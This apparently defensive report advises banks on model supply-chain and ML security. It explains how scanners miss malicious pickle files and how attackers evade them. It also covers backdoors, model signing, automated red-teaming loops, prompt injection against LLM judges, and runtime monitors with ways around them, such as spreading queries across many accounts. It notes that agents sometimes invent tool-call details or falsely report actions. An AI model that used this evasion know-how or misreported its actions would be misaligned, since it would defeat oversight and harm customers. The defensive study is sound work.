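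PyTorch's restricted loader accepts only functions on an allow-list. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model used a function that the loader rejects. Some libraries switch the loader off so their models will work, which leaves users dependent on scanners. The researchers' tool, also called PickleBall, instead creates a separate allow-list for each library by analysing its source code to find which functions its models need.

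A bank can also load the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Reading a password file does not cause an alert by itself, but reading it and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address does. Detection does not depend on which function the attacker used. However, the test may miss malicious code that waits for a certain date or input.

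### How many attacks do scanners miss?

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle-based files. The table combines their results with those of Ali and Case, who ran other tools on the same files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 5 | 16 |
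| ModelAudit | Deny-list and other checks | 2 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allow-list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allow-list for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Isolated loading and use | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield, which watches the model's behaviour, produced no false alarms but missed almost half of the malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (16 of these only printed a message), nine needed Windows or software that the test computer lacked, four were defective and one contained no malicious code. A bank would still want to know about hidden code that only prints a message, because someone put it there.

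The collection probably makes scanners look better than they are. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious files, so the collection contained almost no attacks that had escaped every scanner. One image-recognition library accounted for 51 of the harmless files, and PickleBall blocked 36 of those. It blocked only 15 of the other 201, or 7.5%, which is the more relevant rate for a bank that does not use this library.

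Qin and colleagues tested the same 336 files, after relabelling one as harmless, and got very different results for two of the tools. Their published rates imply that PickleScan wrongly flagged about 95 of the harmless files, compared with 16 in the table. They may have counted milder warnings about unknown functions as alarms. They also found that Fickling, another free scanner, missed only one of 83 malicious files, whereas Ali and Case found that it missed 82 of 84 because it could not read many of them. Both teams found that Fickling flags nearly every harmless file, so its default settings would be of little use to a bank.

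For their full test, Qin and colleagues added more files, including nine attacks designed to get past scanners, for a total of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. ModelScan could scan only 833 of the 1,051. It missed seven of the malicious files it scanned, and its published error rate implies that it could not scan nine other malicious files. If a bank treated a failed scan as a clean result, 16 of the 92 malicious files would get through.

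DITTO missed none of the 92 and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless files. But its developers also assembled the test, and the result depended on which language model judged the files. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could put text in a file to make the language model classify the code as safe, which is a form of prompt injection. This failed against DITTO in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

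None of these three studies tested HiddenLayer's commercial scanner, so a bank cannot tell from their results whether it performs better or worse than the free tools.

### Why malicious files get through

Five of the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed used functions not on its deny-list. Three others fetched the harmful part only while loading, so it was not there for the scanner to read. The scanner stopped reading the last file too early.

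Scanners can also have bugs. JFrog found three in PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* reports that each had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. One arose because PickleScan relied on a file's extension, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-10155 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Another arose because an error in an archive made PickleScan stop before checking the contents, as JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via ZIP file bad CRC* (2025) explains.

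JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's developers released a fix on 9 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). Updating the scanner would not have fixed the flaws during those 72 days. Other researchers found a further flaw that let a malicious file get past the deny-list and send out data when loaded.

Sometimes a scanner cannot read a model file's format and the user doesn't find out. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. A bank's software should treat "not scanned" as a separate result and block any such file until someone has checked it.

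Scanners can also miss malicious code in compressed files. Ali and Case hid such code in five compressed versions of Joblib, a format for saving models such as random forests. ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit missed all five. ModelShield caught them, but the researchers had chosen code that accesses a password key, the kind of behaviour it looks for.

Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield because it covers only models that ModelShield had found. In a separate check of 10,000 models, they confirmed that eight of the models flagged by the other scanners were malicious. ModelShield had detected five of these.

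One of the 41 models opened a connection that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. The model was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only about 10 kB. Comparing the two sizes would have been an easy way to raise suspicion.

### Most alarms are false

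The four other scanners flagged 565 of those 10,000 models. Since only eight were malicious, they flagged about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. JFrog similarly reports that more than 96% of the "unsafe" labels from pickle scans on Hugging Face were false alarms. JFrog sells a rival scanner, but Ali and Case's result makes its figure more believable.

False alarms outnumber real ones because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 2,600. A scanner that caught all 41 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would produce about 1,050 false alarms.

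Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives much larger numbers. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags code that could run, whatever its purpose, so these figures do not show how many issues were attacks or how many models were malicious. The policy is still reasonable for a cautious buyer, because attackers can disguise harmful code.

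JFrog claims that its scanner avoids such false alarms by examining what the code does, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that the scanner labelled harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe", a stronger warning than Protect AI's. Lambda layers let the author of a neural network add custom code. JFrog uses them as its example of false alarms by other scanners. It says those scanners call the layers suspicious without reading the code, and users learn to ignore the warnings.

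A bank can handle false alarms more easily than a public site with millions of models can. Suppose a bank downloads 50 pickle-based models a year and its allow-list blocks 38% of them, as PyTorch's did in the test. Staff would have to review 19 models, which would take less than two working weeks at half a day each. That is a modest amount of work for a method that caught all 84 malicious files.

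The bank could also refuse pickle files and ask for safetensors instead. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The second figure covers only new repositories, so older models may still use pickle, but a bank that chooses recent models should rarely need it.

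### Can a scanner find a backdoor?

A clean scan is almost no evidence that a model's weights are free of backdoors. If someone trained a neural network to approve every payment to one shop, its file could contain the same functions and computation graph as an honest version. Only the weights would differ, and nobody can interpret those one by one. Kellas and colleagues exclude such backdoors from PickleBall's scope. Loading the model in isolation does not help either, because the backdoor only produces a wrong score, without opening files or making network connections.

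Backdoors in the computation graph, such as HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic, are easier to look for because the attacker has to add operations. Protect AI and JFrog both advertise checks for them, but neither company's announcement gives a rate of missed backdoors or false alarms. Malicious operations are also difficult to distinguish from legitimate ones. When Ali and Case tested attacks that misuse TensorFlow operations to read files or run code, ModelScan and ModelAudit flagged some of the attacks but gave the same warnings for harmless models with the same operations.

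To find backdoors in weights, researchers often study how the model responds to altered inputs. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each answer *a* that the model f can give, it looks for a small change δ that makes the model give that answer for almost any input:

minimise over δ: average of L(f(x + δ), a) + λ · size(δ)

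L is the error when the model gives an answer other than *a*, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes large changes. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. The method found backdoors in image classifiers, but it works less well when the trigger is large.

Fraud models are difficult for this method. They have only two answers, "fraud" and "legitimate", so there is little to compare. Small changes to the input can also flip the answer of a fraud model that hasn't been tampered with. In the earlier toy model, a thief could get a payment through by using a known device and reducing the amount. The search might find this ordinary weakness and miss the backdoor.

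A bank cannot rule out backdoors just by testing a model more thoroughly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will reveal. The proof does not show how common such backdoors are.

Tree models are easier to check if the bank has the training data. Training creates each end group in a tree from the records that reach it. The bank can run the training records through the finished model and count how many reach each end group. If none reach a group that subtracts 6 from the fraud score's sum, someone has probably edited the file. This check would not find a backdoor that an attacker planted by putting false records in the training data, because those records would reach the group.

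### What a signature proves

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model, so that a bank can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher first calculates a hash of each file. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the publisher should have:

s = Sign(private key, [H(file₁), H(file₂), …, H(fileₙ)])

The bank recalculates the hashes from its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches them. If someone has changed a single weight from 1.5 to 1.4, that file's hash will differ and the check will fail. The bank should run this check immediately before loading the model, because an insider could alter the file after an earlier check.

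The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a common way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any format or size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the standard. Employees of Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer wrote both.

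Anyone can sign a model, including an attacker, so the bank also has to check whose signature it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the tool does this. The user enters the signer's expected identity and the service that verifies it, and the tool compares both with the signature.

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the file on the download site | Fails |
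| An employee replaced the file on the bank's server | Fails |
| An attacker signed his own model and gave it a similar name | Fails if the bank specifies the right publisher |
| An attacker took over the publisher's release process | Passes if that process signs the model |
| The publisher trained the model on poisoned data | Passes |

Signatures would probably not have stopped the attacker who took control of LiteLLM's release process, and a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

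Signing lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created (Google, 2025). If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data that planted a backdoor, the signature would still be valid. HiddenLayer therefore promises too much when it presents signing as a response to the problem of proving that a model is "exactly what the creator intended", since the developer did not intend the backdoor.

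NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also adopted the standard. If a publisher does not sign its models, the bank can sign a copy after checking it. The signature would reveal later changes, but not tampering before the download.

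Signing may be most useful for models a bank builds itself. The team that validates a fraud model can sign the approved version, and the payment system can reject any other version. An employee who edited the model afterwards would also need the signing key to get it loaded. The bank has to sign the model again each time it is retrained, and someone other than the person who trained it should sign.

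### Keeping a list of components

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its training data, any pre-trained model it started from and the software libraries it uses. Suppose a data broker tells a bank with 200 models that some of the records it supplied in May were false. If the bank had a bill of materials for every model, it could search for the broker's May file and perhaps find that it has to retrain only three models. Otherwise, staff would have to ask the owners of all 200 whether they used the file.

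Maruseac (2025) proposes combining these lists with signatures and model cards (short documents that describe a model). A firm could then find every model trained on a poisoned dataset, even before putting them into use. He presents this as a goal the industry is still working towards.

The lists would also help with compromised libraries. When the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, a bank with up-to-date lists could have searched them for the exact version numbers and then replaced the passwords and keys on the affected computers. The lists would have to include the libraries that other programs install automatically.

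Software can list a model's libraries and file hashes, but it usually cannot identify the training data from the finished model. A bank that buys a model has to rely on the supplier for that information, and the supplier may not know or may prefer not to tell. If the supplier signs the list, the bank can check who wrote it but not whether anything is missing.

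## What do red-team tests and automated test suites find before a model goes live?

Before customers and attackers can reach a model, a bank has to run it on test cases to find out whether it gives good answers. Checking the model's signature and listing its components won't show this. A credit model is tested on past loans, and a chatbot is tested on messages written to mislead it.

### How Giskard's tabular scan works

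Giskard's *Tabular model scan* describes how version 2 of its free library can test a tabular model automatically. The data scientist "wraps" a test set by telling the library which column holds the correct answer, then wraps the model so that the library can send it rows and receive predictions. The library runs a set of detectors and lists the problems they find. The data scientist can turn each problem into a test with a pass mark and run the same tests on the next version of the model.

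Giskard's main detector searches for slices, groups of rows such as "customers under 30", where the model does worse than on the whole test set. By default, it finds them with a decision tree and reports any slice where a measure such as accuracy is more than 5% worse. The table lists this and the other detectors in Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors*.

| Detector | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Performance bias | Slices with worse results than the whole test set |
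| Text perturbation | Predictions that change when text has typos or different capital letters |
| Ethical bias | Predictions that change when text mentions another gender, nationality or religion |
| Overconfidence and underconfidence | Slices where the model is often too sure or too unsure |
| Data leakage | Predictions that use information the model should not have |
| Stochasticity | Different predictions for the same input |

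Most of these problems concern quality or bias and can occur without an attacker. The two detectors that alter inputs change only text, so they cannot test a fraud model whose features are all numbers and categories.

### Seven failed tests on a credit model

Giskard's *German credit scoring [scikit-learn]*, a tutorial, applies the scan to a logistic regression model. The data is a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, of which 700 were repaid, and a fifth are used as the test set. The model failed all seven tests that the scan produced.

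Six of the tests measure precision, which here appears to be the share of borrowers accepted by the model who repaid. The pass mark is 0.754, which is 95% of the overall precision of 0.794 (127 of 160 borrowers). The seventh test measures recall, the share of good borrowers that the model accepted. Its pass mark is 0.862, which is 95% of the overall recall of 0.907 (127 of 140). The last column below is calculated from these totals and the published results for each slice.

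| Slice | Rows | Measure | Result in slice | Result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has another instalment plan with a bank | 32 | Precision | 0.60 | About 0.83 |
| Has less than 200 marks in a current account | 58 | Precision | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Less than a year in current job | 37 | Precision | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Loan of 17 months or more | 112 | Precision | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Main property is a car or similar | 69 | Precision | 0.72 | 0.83 |
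| Women | 54 | Precision | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Divorced | 68 | Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The result for women is weak evidence of a problem. A precision of 0.737 is consistent with 28 of 38 accepted women repaying. The standard error, which measures how much such a figure varies by chance, is √(0.737 × 0.263 / 38), or about 0.07. That is larger than the gap between 0.737 and the overall precision of 0.794. If one more of the 38 women had repaid, the model would have passed. Precision counts only the people the model accepted, so the failure also does not mean that it refused too many women.

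The scan makes such false alarms more likely by searching many slices and reporting the worst. The German data has 21 columns, so the scan could easily compare 40 slices. Even if the model were equally good in all of them, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag two on average. The Giskard developer mattbit acknowledged in a 2023 GitHub discussion, *More rigorous evaluation of significance of performance metrics*, that this can produce many false positives.

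Giskard has since added an optional correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It calculates a p-value for each slice, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × α

and reports the first k slices. Here m is the number of slices compared and α is the share of false alarms the bank will tolerate among its alerts. With 40 slices and α = 5%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.00125. Of the seven failures, only the one for small current-account balances would probably survive, because its p-value is below 0.001.

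The correction is off by default. According to mattbit, the statistical tests do not work well for some measures, such as balanced accuracy. In 2024, a user asked in the same discussion whether Giskard had ever checked how many of its alerts were real, and nobody there answered. The user suggested keeping a second test set to see whether the same slices fail again, a sensible check that a bank could do itself.

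The scan also did not flag the model's failure to identify defaulters, which is probably its biggest weakness. If 33 of the 160 accepted borrowers defaulted and the test set contained 60 defaulters, the model missed more than half of them. The slice detector cannot report this because it compares each group with the model's own average, so a model that performed equally badly for every group would pass.

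Giskard's *Insurance charges prediction [LGBM]* runs the scan on a gradient boosting model that predicts medical costs. All four failures again concern slices: two regions, women and non-smokers. When the tutorial's squared errors are converted to dollars, the model's typical error in the southeast is about $4,150, and the pass mark is about $4,130. An insurer would have little reason to delay a model over a $20 difference, so it should choose its own pass marks before running the tests.

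### Would the scan find an evasion attack?

The scan might find evidence of evasion in past data, but it does not search for new attacks. Suppose a bank's fraud model often misses fraud from previously seen devices. If the test set contains enough of those frauds, the scan could flag "known device" as a weak slice. But it would not show that a thief with a known device can spend up to €674, as in the earlier toy model, or that this is the thief's cheapest way past the threshold.

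The bank could write that test itself. It could take 1,000 past frauds that the model caught, change the device in each to a known one, recalculate the features that depend on the device and count how many the model still catches. A pass mark of, say, 80% would make this a repeatable test. The bank's fraud team would have to choose the changes, because the library has no information about which ones a thief could make or what they would cost. A later section covers HiddenLayer's assessment of a fraud model.

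Version 3 of the library lacks the automatic scan, and Giskard does not plan to add version 2's ready-made tests for machine learning models. A bank that has built a test suite with those tests must therefore stay on version 2 or rewrite its tests.

### How automated red teaming works

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. People can do this by typing messages to a chatbot, but they are slow and may run out of ideas. Automated tools use other language models to write the attacks and judge the results.

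Suppose an insurer wants to know whether its claims agent would reveal another customer's address.

1. The tester gives an attacker model this goal and a description of the agent.
2. The attacker model writes a message, for example a request from someone who claims to be the customer's daughter.
3. The agent replies, and perhaps looks up a record.
4. A judge model reads the exchange and decides whether the attack succeeded.
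5. If it failed, the attacker model reads the reply and tries something else. The agent may have asked for a policy number, so the next message includes a false one.

The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the attempts run out. The agent-testing tool in *SIRAJ* (2025) tries up to three times and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. It separately reports how many attacks succeeded after the agent had first refused. The insurer could use this figure to see whether refusals usually hold against a persistent caller.

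Simpler tools send a fixed list of messages. They are cheaper and make it easier to compare versions of an agent, but they cannot follow up on a reply. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on 30 test challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation may not explain the whole gap, because people who can write attack software may also be better at choosing attacks.

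A tool that tests agents should check what they did as well as what they wrote. An agent might reply "I have sent the money" without making a payment, or refuse a request after it has already opened another customer's record. *T-MAP* (2026) therefore sorts each attack into one of four levels, from a refusal to a harmful action that the agent carried out. A bank can give its agent a test copy of the payment system and then check the records for unauthorised payments. Ordinary software can do this check, so the result does not depend on a judge model.

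### When the judge is wrong

Some results cannot be checked against a record. For example, whether a chatbot gave misleading pension advice depends on the meaning of its reply, so the testing tool needs a judge to assess it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judge models do this when someone is attacking the model under test. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four language models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that one judge model had flagged as harmful.

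People agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. The paper gives this share as 78%, but its counts show that it swapped the two percentages. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

This result applies only to replies that the first judge had marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The researchers did not label the replies it considered safe, and most of those were probably obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so the result does not show that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. However, a red-team report lists the replies marked as harmful as successes, so a bank that receives such a report should have people read them.

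A bank can correct the reported success rate if people check a random sample of the successes:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of reported successes that are real

If a tool reports that 40% of attacks succeeded and people confirm 22% of a sample of those successes, the corrected rate is about 9%. This removes false alarms but does not add the successful attacks that the tool missed, so the bank should also check some of the reported failures.

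False alarms build up when a tool makes many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of the same request and stops when one succeeds. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies, so the report would show a successful attack for nearly every request even if the chatbot never did anything wrong.

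The choice of judge can also change which model a bank would consider safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which researchers scored the same attack on two models in two ways. Under fixed rules, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Text in the conversation can also manipulate the judge, since it is a language model too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges' resistance to manipulation depended heavily on which model did the judging and how its instructions were worded. No defence it tested was best in every respect.

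### Do different tools agree?

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four free tools: Garak (associated with Nvidia), Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and version 2 of Giskard's library. The researchers worked at Fujitsu, which made none of the tools. They ran each tool on the same four language models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check how the tools had judged them.

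The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each tool reported as successful. A jailbreak is a message designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The last column gives the largest margin of error that the researchers found for the tool's judge on these attacks.

| Tool | Messages | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
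| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% | 17% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% | 14% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% | 16% |

GPT-4o looked about seven times as vulnerable in Garak's report as in Giskard's. The most vulnerable model also differed by tool. Giskard's attacks worked best on Command R, while PyRIT's worked best on Mistral Small. Judge errors are too small to explain most of these gaps, which probably arise mainly because the tools send different attacks. A bank can therefore use one tool's success rates to compare two versions of the same chatbot, but it cannot compare them with another tool's rates.

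Giskard and PyRIT, which rely more on judge models, had the most reliable judges overall. Garak mostly searches replies for particular words, and its error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% in one attack category. Giskard also used some fixed rules, and it counted one model's reply that it was "able and willing to make unethical content" as a refusal because the reply contained the word "unethical". In another test, a model correctly refused to help hack a school's computers, but Giskard's judge recorded a failure because the tool had invented a requirement that the model offer users a way to report problems.

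Brokman and colleagues tested versions from late 2024, and Giskard has since replaced its scan for language models. Their comparison is therefore more useful as evidence that such tools can disagree than as a guide to which one a bank should buy today.

Suppliers' own comparisons are less informative. According to Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations*, the testing company Vijil claims that its new product's attacks succeed 1.5 times as often as those of its closest competitor. The announcement does not name the competitor. It also does not explain how Vijil counted successes, so some of the difference could come from wrongly counting more failed attacks as successes.

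### Why a clean report does not prove safety

If a tool sends an insurer's agent 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 1%, even if the 300 were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. At that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attacks are also unlikely to resemble the sample used in a test. The agents in Pai and Xian's simulated bank resisted most prompt injection attempts but few attempts involving money mules. The insurer should ask which kinds of attack a test included and have its own fraud investigators add cases from their work.

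A report also covers only the version tested. The insurer may later give the agent a new tool, or the supplier may update the language model. Rerunning attacks that once worked is a good way to check whether old weaknesses have returned. However, developers may have fixed the agent's response to those exact messages and little else, so each round should include some new attacks.

### What Giskard's Phare benchmark measures

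Giskard also publishes a benchmark of widely used language models. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish for false statements, bias and harmful advice. All four authors worked at Giskard.

Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to correct a false claim when the user sounded confident, and their accuracy fell by up to 15%. Instructions to keep answers short made 11 models significantly more likely to repeat misinformation, with accuracy falling by up to 20%. A bank that tells its customer service chatbot to be brief may therefore make it less accurate.

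The models also made mistakes when they called tools. Accuracy dropped most when the user left out a necessary detail, because models tended to invent it instead of asking for it. For example, a bank customer might ask an agent to transfer money to her landlord without giving an amount, and the agent might make one up.

Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged most of the answers by vote, and people checked about 100 to 200 of the decisions in each category. The judges and the people agreed 95% to 98% of the time. Agreement was much lower in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, probably because its questions had less clear answers and it used attacks that distort the replies. However, the three judges were also among the models tested, so they may have favoured their own answers.

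Le Jeune and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when testing the effects of confidence and brevity. Giskard's benchmark therefore controls for chance results more strictly than its tabular scan does by default.

The first version of Phare did not test jailbreaks. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports results from a second version that does, using well-known techniques. All of Anthropic's models resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Google's models, except Gemini 3 Pro, resisted fewer than 50%, and one resisted only 27%. Google DeepMind helps to fund Phare, as do the EU and Bpifrance, so Google's poor results suggest that its funding did not bias the scores in its favour. But Giskard sells tests for language models and benefits if customers believe the models are unsafe.

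Berenstein also found that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than those from 18 months earlier. Smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones, perhaps because they could not decode a disguised request. A bank that replaced one of these smaller models with a more capable one could therefore lose some protection against jailbreaks.

By 2026, Phare covered more than 50 models. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* says recent models are generally safer, but the trend line on the same page has an R² of 0.00, so a model's age explains almost none of the variation in the score shown.

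Phare can help a bank choose a language model, but it does not test the bank's own chatbot, which also has the bank's instructions, documents, tools and guardrails. These additions could make the chatbot safer than the model alone, or let an attacker move money. Phare's standards may also be too loose for a bank. When it checks a tool call, it accepts any number within 5% of the right one. That is reasonable for converting pounds to kilograms, but an agent that paid €1,040 instead of €1,000 would also pass.

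## Can monitoring detect an attack on a model in use?

Tests before launch cover only the attacks the testers thought of. Once a model is in use, a bank can also watch its inputs and outputs for signs of attack. This is called runtime monitoring.

### What the monitor receives

*Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022) describes how HiddenLayer's product works with predictive models, such as those for fraud or credit. A small program on the bank's computers sends a copy of every input and prediction to HiddenLayer's cloud service, which analyses them and returns alerts. The program collects each input after the bank's software has turned it into a vector (a row of numbers).

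In the earlier toy fraud model, the columns are the amount, whether the device is new, whether the payment is abroad and the account's age in months. If a thief tries to spend €900, then switches to a known device and finally lowers the amount, the service receives this:

| Input vector | Score |
|---|---|
| (900, 1, 1, 10) | 0.92 |
| (900, 0, 1, 10) | 0.71 |
| (600, 0, 1, 10) | 0.43 |

Avendano says HiddenLayer cannot reconstruct the original data from these vectors. This claim is more convincing for photographs than for payments, because a value such as the payment amount may enter the model unchanged. A bank should therefore treat the vectors as customer data.

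The vectors do not show who made each payment. Avendano suggests comparing successive inputs from the same requester, which works for an online service where each customer has an account. But a bank's own payment software sends every query to its fraud model, so the bank would have to add a card or device identifier. Without one, the monitor could not distinguish three similar payments by one thief from three by different customers.

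HiddenLayer's staff tested the product against free attack tools, including one that searches for ways to evade a card-fraud model. Avendano reports "a flurry of alerts" during an attack on a malware detector, but gives no detection or false-positive rates for any of the attacks. Academic research is therefore a better guide to what such monitoring can do.

### Repeated queries, unusual queries and drifting scores

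An attacker searching for a way past a model often changes his input a little at a time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for the near-duplicates that this produces. The monitor stores recent queries and measures the distance between each new query x and each stored query z, for example with

d(x, z) = √( Σᵢ ((xᵢ − zᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

Here sᵢ is the usual spread of column i. Scaling by sᵢ keeps columns with large numbers, such as amounts in euros, from outweighing the others. The monitor raises an alarm if a new query is very close to many stored ones.

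*Blacklight* (2020) made the comparison faster by turning pieces of each query into short codes. It detected every attack in its original tests on images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) later tested Blacklight on streams that also contained harmless but similar images, such as stills from a security camera. On the harder of two image sets, Blacklight caught an average of 91% of attack queries but wrongly flagged 42% of harmless ones. Tuning removed the false alarms but cut the detection rate to 54%.

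The 42% false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines the rate in two ways. In a stream of 7,000 harmless images and 50 attack queries, it would mean about 2,900 false alarms if it is the share of harmless images flagged, but only about 33 if it is the share of alarms that are false.

Banks would have the same problem with similar but harmless queries. Thousands of customers may pay €9.99 to the same streaming service on the same day, and their payments would look nearly identical in the toy model's four columns.

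Lee and colleagues reduced false alarms by also checking whether the scores drift. An attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answer, so his scores tend to move in one direction, as in the table above. Scores for unrelated payments go up and down at random. The researchers measured this with the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

In this formula, n is the number of similar queries and rₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. A large Q means that the scores depend on earlier ones. The combined method caught 98% to 100% of attack queries, with false-positive rates of 0% to 9%.

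The detector needed at least 15 similar queries before it could run the test, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on one image set and 45 on the other. That may be too late for a bank, because an attacker needs only five exact scores to copy the toy model, and a card thief may stop after three attempts.

Another approach is to look for queries unlike those honest users send. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, trained a model to estimate how likely each input is under normal use, and blocked inputs whose likelihood fell below a threshold. In tests against two attacks that copy a model using artificial images, this method blocked 96.5% of the queries from one and all of those from the other, but it also blocked 17% of harmless images.

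This approach would probably miss the five queries that copy the toy model. Payments of €100 and €200 from a known device are both ordinary, so the attack is visible only when someone compares the five queries with each other. Schwarzer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might work less well against an attacker who tried to make his queries look normal.

The evidence closest to tabular data comes from malware detection, where a model's input may be a row of yes-or-no features. In *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), attacks got past models protected by earlier monitors at least 60% of the time in most cases. The attackers swapped whole features instead of making tiny changes, so their queries were less alike. A thief who switches from a new device to a known one also changes a whole feature. The paper's own monitor, which combines several signs of attack, reduced the success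 rate to at most about 18% in the same test.

That monitor kept the last 10,000 queries. At a payment company with 5 billion transactions a year, like an unnamed customer in a case study by HiddenLayer (2024), this history would fill in about a minute. The monitor would need a much longer history, or a separate one for each card, to connect two attempts an hour apart.

### Attackers with many accounts or their own copy

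Monitoring each account separately fails if the attacker spreads queries across many accounts. PRADA, an older method, assumes that the distances between an honest user's queries follow a bell curve, and checks whether each account's queries fit that pattern. In tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, it caught about 84% of 200 attack queries from a single account but none when the queries were split among 100 accounts, because two queries per account gave it no distribution to check.

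A monitor can compare accounts with each other instead of examining each one separately. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on real conversations with a chatbot. Fifty simulated attackers together sent about 1,640 questions a week to collect answers for training a copy of the chatbot's model. Each sent about as many questions as an ordinary user, and monitors that examined one account at a time caught them in at most 1% of the weeks.

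The group monitor represents the way an account's questions differ from normal traffic as a vector y. One version then compares accounts a and b by calculating

r = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

A value near 1 means the two accounts differ from normal in the same direction, even if each differs only slightly. The monitor looks for groups of accounts with high values between them. Three versions caught simple attacks in 86% to 100% of 17 later weeks and raised false alarms about 2% of the time. A firm that ran such a monitor weekly would get about one false alarm a year.

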